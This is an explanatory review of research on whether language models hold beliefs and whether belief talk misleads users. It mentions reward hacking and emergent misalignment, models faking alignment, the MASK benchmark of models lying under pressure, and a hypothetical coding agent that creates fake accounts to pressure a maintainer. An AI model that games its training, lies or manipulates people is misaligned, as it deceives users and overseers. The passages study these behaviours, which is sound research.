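Role-play most clearly separates what a model says from how a truth probe scores it. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin, who accepted that an invisible aether carries light. They tested whether the models defended such claims when challenged and reasoned from them in other tasks. They also measured how far a truth probe's score for the claims moved, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Prompts made the models talk in character but changed the probe's scores little. The table gives their results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of further training.

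| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 exchanges in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper training on a character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Emergent misalignment means that training on narrow harmful material makes a model behave badly across many subjects. The shift in that row is for false claims about historical atrocities, so the comparison with Darwin's beliefs is only rough. Even so, the first row looks like a change in how the model talks, while the other two involve something that also affects how it reasons. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes might measure how well a statement fits its context rather than whether the model believes it.

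A revised belief should also affect what a model learns later. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this in *Shallow Beliefs* using reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training tasks to score well without doing what the developers wanted. Models that learn to reward hack can become misaligned more broadly. The researchers first trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models came to describe it favourably, but they still became strongly misaligned after learning to do it. Presenting reward hacking as acceptable during the later training itself prevented this misalignment. The documents had changed what the models said about reward hacking without removing its association with bad behaviour.

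These experiments suggest several ways to tell a belief from a habit. A revised belief should affect how a model does tasks that never mention it, such as programming an oven, and the model should not bring it up where it is irrelevant. Slocum and colleagues found that their simplest training made models bring up the implanted subject when answering distantly related questions. They largely corrected this by marking the training documents with a prefix and mixing in ordinary text.

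A belief should also give way to good evidence. Most of Slocum and colleagues' tests of robustness measured resistance to challenge, but a model can keep repeating a claim under challenge without believing it. A more revealing test would give the model with the false baking temperature the results of a hundred cakes baked at that temperature and a hundred baked at the correct one. If the model held a belief, it should lower the temperature in its recipes, oven code and budget together.

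Friedman and Duede raise the possibility that a model has accurate, coherent internal states that guide its answers but only accepts what they represent, rather than believing it. A lawyer, for example, may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent, and reason consistently from that, without believing it. Philosophers distinguish acceptance from belief by changing what is at stake, because a change of purpose can change what people accept but shouldn't change what they believe. Probes can't easily rule out that a model only accepts what it represents. Finding out would require observing its behaviour in many settings, and Friedman and Duede argue that research on models' internal states should start from such observations.

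David Chalmers has proposed a research programme, which he calls propositional interpretability, for identifying a system's attitudes from its internal states. The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* explains that researchers need to know whether a system believes that there is a war, fears one or wants to start one, not just whether the concept "war" is active in its network. His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. An entry for a chess program might record the goal of winning and a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will achieve it. Chalmers doesn't require these attitudes to be conscious, and on his account even a thermostat has simple versions of them.

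Existing methods provide only parts of such a log. Probes mostly show that a state carries information, while the technique Meng and colleagues used to trace the Eiffel Tower fact shows that a state affects the output, but only for one fact at a time. Chalmers thinks that partial logs are feasible but that a complete one is impossible, because a system could have infinitely many attitudes. A partial log would still need a way to describe cases like the model that calculated with an inverse cube law but called it false when asked to criticise it. An entry stating only that the model believed the law, or that it didn't, would predict just one of these two behaviours.

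## Whether talk of belief leads people into error

Shanahan's practical claim is that words such as "knows" and "believes" create many false expectations about language models, because people forget that they are using shorthand. For example, anyone who hears that a model "believes" in an inverse cube law of gravity will expect it to defend the law when asked to criticise a text that uses it. The model that Slocum and colleagues trained on that law did the opposite. Studies of users can test Shanahan's claim because it is about people.

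### What would confirm the claim

A direct test would show two randomly chosen groups the same answers from the same chatbot. One group would read that the chatbot "knows" a lot of geography, and the other that it "predicts" likely words about geography. Shanahan would have good evidence for his claim if the first group made more mistakes, such as accepting false answers or assuming that the chatbot looked something up when it didn't.

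The researchers would also have to count the true answers that people rejected, because distrust causes mistakes too. The hypothetical results below assume that the chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them true.

| Description | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Correct judgements (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Knows" | 76 | 15 | 81 |
| "Predicts" | 60 | 5 | 75 |

The group that read "knows" accepted three times as many wrong answers as the other group, a difference of 10, but it also rejected 16 fewer right answers, so it judged more answers correctly overall. The word "knows" therefore did more harm than good only if accepting a wrong answer is more than 1.6 times as bad as rejecting a right one. It probably is when the question is about a drug dose, though probably not in a pub quiz.

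Existing studies often don't separate the possible causes of error. People may overrate a chatbot because of how others describe it, because of how its own answers are worded ("I am sure that..."), or because it writes fluently. Shanahan worries about fluency as well as careless description. If fluency causes most of the error, describing chatbots more carefully will help only a little.

### How other people describe the system

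No one appears to have run a randomised experiment that describes a working chatbot to some users with "knows" and to others with "predicts", and then counts their mistakes. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) came closest, but it measured the effect of wording on trust, not on mistakes. The researchers, who included Emily Bender, a co-writer of the octopus argument, invented 16 AI products and paired them by type, such as two personal assistants. They wrote two short advertisements for each product, one that described it in human terms and one that didn't. Some of the advertisements in human terms used verbs of thought like "know", "believe" and "decide". Each of 954 participants saw one product of a pair described in human terms and the other in plain language, and chose the one they would trust more.

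When people chose a product for their own use, they picked the human-like description 2,544 times (51%) and the plain one 2,441 times (49%), which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. In the first round, wording about knowing and believing seemed to make products more appealing, and people chose it 56.5% of the time. The researchers then moved each kind of human-like wording to different products, and the share for knowing and believing fell to 49.8%. People still preferred human-like descriptions of the products that this wording had originally described, even though those descriptions now used another kind of human-like wording. The type of product therefore probably explains the first result better than the verbs do.

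Participants often explained their choices by citing what could go wrong. For example, one participant would trust AI more to transport goods than people. This suggests they were thinking more about the task than the vocabulary. But choosing between two imaginary products is very different from deciding whether to believe an answer, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about whether talk of belief leads people into error.

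Stone (2025) reported a similar result for news stories in a conference poster, *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*. The 529 participants read stories that used either human-like or computational metaphors, and the type of metaphor made no difference to the mental capacities they attributed to language models. They rated ChatGPT's capacity for thinking above that of infants and animals, whichever kind of story they had read.

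A stronger intervention did change people's opinions. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. The videos were based on Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, one presented them as tools for certain tasks, and one presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own.

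Participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had watched the companion video gave an average of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, so people had drawn conclusions beyond what it told them. The machine video did not noticeably lower the ratings, even though it explained the mechanism. However, people who saw the companion video reported less trust in the models' output (4.31 out of 7) than people who saw the tool video (4.77), so attributing more of a mind to a system evidently doesn't always mean trusting its answers more.

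Nine months later, Chen and colleagues tested whether the videos changed what people did. They gave 604 new participants eight obscure questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. Each question came with an answer from an imaginary model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time. The groups differed by about two percentage points, which was not significant.

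The machine video had one effect, which was to make people agree less often with self-contradictory answers (57% of the time, compared with 62% for participants overall). In this experiment, self-contradictory answers were right as often as the others, so distrusting them could not help people get more questions right. Outside the laboratory, self-contradictory answers are usually more likely to be wrong, so the extra caution would probably help.

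The study also suggests that people don't use "knows" and "believes" about chatbots in the same way. The researchers grouped the 40 capacities by whether their ratings tended to rise and fall together. "Knowing things" fell in a group with doing computations and remembering things, and "holding beliefs" in a group with having free will and being self-aware. In the second experiment, the average rating was 5.22 for the five capacities in the first group and 2.19 for the five in the second. Many people therefore seem willing to say that a chatbot knows things without crediting it with beliefs, although most philosophers think that knowing something involves believing it. If people do use the words this way, "knows" may mislead users less than Shanahan fears, because they already take it to imply much less of a mind than "believes" does.

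Descriptions of AI systems may have a larger effect on whom people blame. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites research by Petersen and Almor, who found that describing a system as an agent or as an instrument changed how people divided responsibility for harm between the system and its creators. A user could judge every answer correctly and still blame the wrong party if one caused harm.

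### How the chatbot's own answers are worded

Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, studied how people respond when a chatbot calls itself "I" instead of "the system". The participants, 2,165 Americans aged 18 to 90, used a simulated chatbot that either only wrote or also spoke. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports that using "I" did not make people see the chatbot as more human-like overall. It had small effects on how accurate and how risky they thought its information was, and these sometimes went in opposite directions.

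Expressions of certainty matter much more. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The questions were trivia or multiple-choice questions on specialist subjects. Each participant read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each was right. They couldn't see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities.

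The measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones was how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Participants scored 59 or 60%, and the models' own confidence scored 75 to 78%, where guessing would score 50%. The models' token probabilities therefore contained information about which answers to trust that their explanations did not convey. On the multiple-choice questions, people also thought the models were right more often than they were.

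Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People's confidence fell at each step. People were also more confident after long explanations than short ones, and least confident when given only the answer and how sure the model was. But the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They did so 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with none, a difference too small to mean much.

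This is some of the best evidence that people misjudge what models know, and it doesn't depend on anyone describing the models as knowing things. Most participants lacked the expertise to check the answers, so they had to rely on the explanations. The researchers also deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time. People would make fewer mistakes with a chatbot that is usually right, even if they were just as bad at spotting its errors.

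Fluency is harder to study separately, because a clumsy answer often contains less information as well. Length is a rough substitute for fluency, and the effect of length supports Shanahan's worry. *The Embodied Hijack* cites research in which users took fluent text as evidence of understanding even when a system's failures on unfamiliar tasks suggested otherwise. It also cites a review that found people attributing beliefs and goals to systems they admitted had none. These people may have been using a convenient shorthand, as Shanahan does with his car's navigation system, or they may have known the facts and been misled anyway, and only their decisions could show which.

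An AI assistant's wrong answers can mislead people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes experiments in which Shaw and Nave let 1,372 people consult an AI assistant while solving reasoning puzzles. Accurate advice improved people's results, while faulty advice made them do worse than people who had no assistant. Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it led them to the wrong answer. Shaw and Nave did not test whether human-like wording contributed to these effects.

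### Attributing knowledge and taking advice

People's opinions of a chatbot might affect how much they rely on it, even if descriptions do little to change those opinions. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans to rate ChatGPT on 20 mental states. Ten concerned intelligence, including knowing, memory and reasoning, and ten concerned experience, such as fear and happiness. On a scale from 1 to 100, the average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

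The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer they saw ChatGPT's supposed choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants, which let the researchers control its quality. People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice more often, while those who attributed more experience to it did so slightly less often.

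Colombatto and colleagues also asked participants whether ChatGPT was conscious, and 57% thought there was at least some possibility that it was. These participants reported more trust in ChatGPT but were no more likely to take its advice. Surveys that measure only reported trust in a chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to how people will act.

The link between attributed intelligence and advice-taking fits Shanahan's claim, but it is a correlation. People who already rely on ChatGPT may conclude that it knows a lot, or general enthusiasm for technology may explain both. The study also measured reliance, not error. The advice was right 62.5% of the time and participants' first answers 62.7%, so someone who switched at every disagreement would have done about as well as someone who never switched. Participants switched in 58% of disagreements, and their final answers were right 63.1% of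 the time.

### Human-like language among researchers

Shanahan addressed his warning to researchers as well as the public. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how often researchers write about their systems in human-like terms. Their method hides a word such as "model" in a sentence and has a small language model predict the missing word. The score for the sentence is

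ln(P("he" or "she") / P("it"))

If the small model gives "he" and "she" a combined probability of 0.3 and "it" 0.2 (invented figures), the score is ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41. A sentence counts as human-like if it scores above zero, and an abstract counts if at least one of its sentences does.

Among nearly 159,000 computer science papers that mentioned a system, network or model, the share whose abstracts described the technology in human-like terms rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. For papers about language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. The method picks up human-like phrasing of every kind, so the figures don't show how often researchers wrote that a model "believes" something, and they don't show that anyone was misled.

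Ibrahim and Cheng examine the assumptions behind describing models in human terms. One is that a model should reason in words, as people seem to. Developers have had great success with models that write out their steps, but other researchers have since trained models to reason with internal vectors that they never turn into words. Another assumption is that exams written for people are good tests of models. Such exams can miss weaknesses that people don't have, such as doing worse on a problem merely because its answer is an improbable string of words.

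A third assumption is that human-like behaviour reflects human-like intentions. Researchers who want to know whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims may look for signs of discomfort or hesitation in its text. But post-training may have taught the model to write that way, in which case these signs are little evidence of its aims. Researchers who relied on them would be making a mistake close to the one Shanahan describes, because they would be expecting the words to mean what they mean when a person uses them.

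The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues similarly object to calling a model's written steps its "thoughts", and prefer "intermediate computations". According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, they argue that such words have led even experts to overestimate models and pursue doubtful lines of research. Whatever the steps are called, there is good reason to be cautious about them, because they may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

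These examples show that assuming models are like people can be wrong, but not that the vocabulary caused the assumption. For example, a researcher might test a model with an exam written for people because the exam was already available. Ibrahim and Cheng also acknowledge that thinking of models in human terms led to successful methods, including step-by-step reasoning and instruction tuning. They want researchers to keep thinking this way and also to think of models in non-human terms.

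### The opposite error

People can also expect too little of a system. *Against LLM reductionism* objects to calling language models "just" autocomplete engines or pattern matchers, because "just" implies further claims that are false or at least unproven, such as that models only memorise text and can't deal with anything unlike their training data. Someone who believed this would not ask a chatbot for help it could easily give, and might not take precautions against harm it could do.

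People who refuse to talk about models' beliefs also lose a useful way to predict what strong models will decide, as experiments by Smolin and Wilder showed. Smolin and Wilder suggest that attributing beliefs could also help users understand a model's decisions. Developers might use these attributions to train the states behind a model's behaviour directly, instead of correcting only its outputs.

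What people infer from a description of a chatbot matters more than the description itself. "It predicts tokens" is true but doesn't imply that the chatbot is unreliable, and "it knows geography" may be a fair summary of its test results but doesn't imply that it has checked a map. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* warns that people who wrongly attribute mental states to AI companions may give them misplaced trust and empathy, and perhaps neglect other people. But it does not rule out that some of these attributions are correct, and discouraging correct ones would itself lead people into error.

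Nobody seems to have measured how often being told that chatbots only predict words leads people to underrate them. The evidence that dismissive language misleads people is therefore no better than the evidence that "knows" and "believes" mislead them.

### Telling a lie from a mistake

Some notion of belief is especially hard to avoid when a chatbot says something false, because a false statement is normally a lie only if the speaker believes it to be false. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models lie in this sense. The researchers give a model a reason to say something false, for example by having it speak for a company with something to hide. They also ask it about the same fact in several neutral ways. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and a statement under pressure that contradicts them counts as a lie. The researchers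 measure accuracy separately, by comparing the neutral answers with the facts.

Applied to the question about Rwanda's southern neighbour, the test would give these verdicts.

| Neutral answers | Statement under pressure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Burundi | Burundi | Honest and correct |
| Burundi | Tanzania | A lie |
| Tanzania | Tanzania | Honest but mistaken |
| Tanzania | Burundi | A lie that happens to be true |
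| Sometimes one, sometimes the other | Either | No stable belief, so no verdict |

A test that only compared statements with the facts could not distinguish the second row from the third. The two cases need different remedies because a mistaken model needs better information, which might only make a deceptive model more effective at deceiving people.

The benchmark defines a model's belief as what the model consistently says when nothing pushes it towards another answer. The method would therefore miss a model that told the same lie in the neutral conversations. It also does not separately measure an intention to deceive, which many definitions of lying require.

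Ibrahim and Cheng prefer to describe such behaviour as role-play, because this draws attention to the prompt, the training data and the effects of post-training. That is useful for finding the cause. But a researcher still has to know the model's output outside the role to recognise that the role changes it.

The same question arises when a model acts instead of just answering. Suppose a coding agent creates several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a software project. Calling the agent dishonest presupposes that it had information that the accounts were fake when it presented them as genuine. This does not require beliefs in Shanahan's full sense, and Chalmers's quasi-beliefs might be enough. But someone who refused to use any such notion could report only that the accounts were fake, not that the agent had been dishonest.

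### Ways of talking compared

The main proposals for talking about chatbots protect people from different mistakes. Each could describe the answer about Burundi.

| Way of talking | Example | Mistake it helps to prevent | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder of the mechanism | "It produced the words most likely to come next" | Assuming that the chatbot checked a map | Which answers are reliable |
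| Role-play | "It is playing a knowledgeable assistant" | Taking "I am sure" as a person's word | How well it plays the part on this subject |
| "Quasi-" | "It quasi-believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda" | Assuming that it has a mind like ours | What the prefix means, for most readers |
| Belief talk with stated limits | "It knows where countries are but is often wrong about villages" | Trusting it equally on every subject | Whether it literally knows anything |

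Shanahan recommends that people stop now and then to recall how the systems work. Chen and colleagues tested something similar with their machine video, which made people more cautious about self-contradictory answers but didn't change how much of a mind they saw in the models. Longer teaching doesn't necessarily do more. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes week-long workshops in which school students programmed the voice assistant Alexa. Afterwards, the students thought Alexa was more intelligent and felt closer to it, and they didn't see it as significantly less human-like. A reminder of how the systems work also applies equally to every answer, so it can lower a user's general trust but can't help her pick out the false answers.

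The philosopher Jonathan Birch has proposed ways of making the role-play visible to users. A chatbot could occasionally drop its character to remind users that it is playing one, or regularly prompt them to adjust its personality, as players do with video game characters. These measures might work well against the impression that the chatbot is a lasting friend. They seem less suited to factual questions, because a user who asks where Burundi is needs to know whether the answer is right, regardless of who or what gives it.

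The prefix "quasi-" is most useful in research papers, where writers can define it once and then describe a model's behaviour without taking a side on whether the model has a mind. In ordinary speech, people would probably soon drop it, since it is as easy to leave out as the asterisk in "belief*", which Schwitzgebel expects people to drop.

Plain talk of knowledge and belief is the easiest to understand, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts such words as shorthand when their scope is explicit. Steyvers and colleagues found some evidence that stating limits helps. They selected from their results the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared only when that confidence was low. In these cases, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong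 ones. They did not choose more correct answers themselves, presumably because realising that one option is doubtful doesn't show which of the other three is right.

The same approach could apply to descriptions of a whole system. A developer who wanted to write that a chatbot "knows where countries are but is often wrong about villages" would have to test it on both first, and again whenever the model changed.
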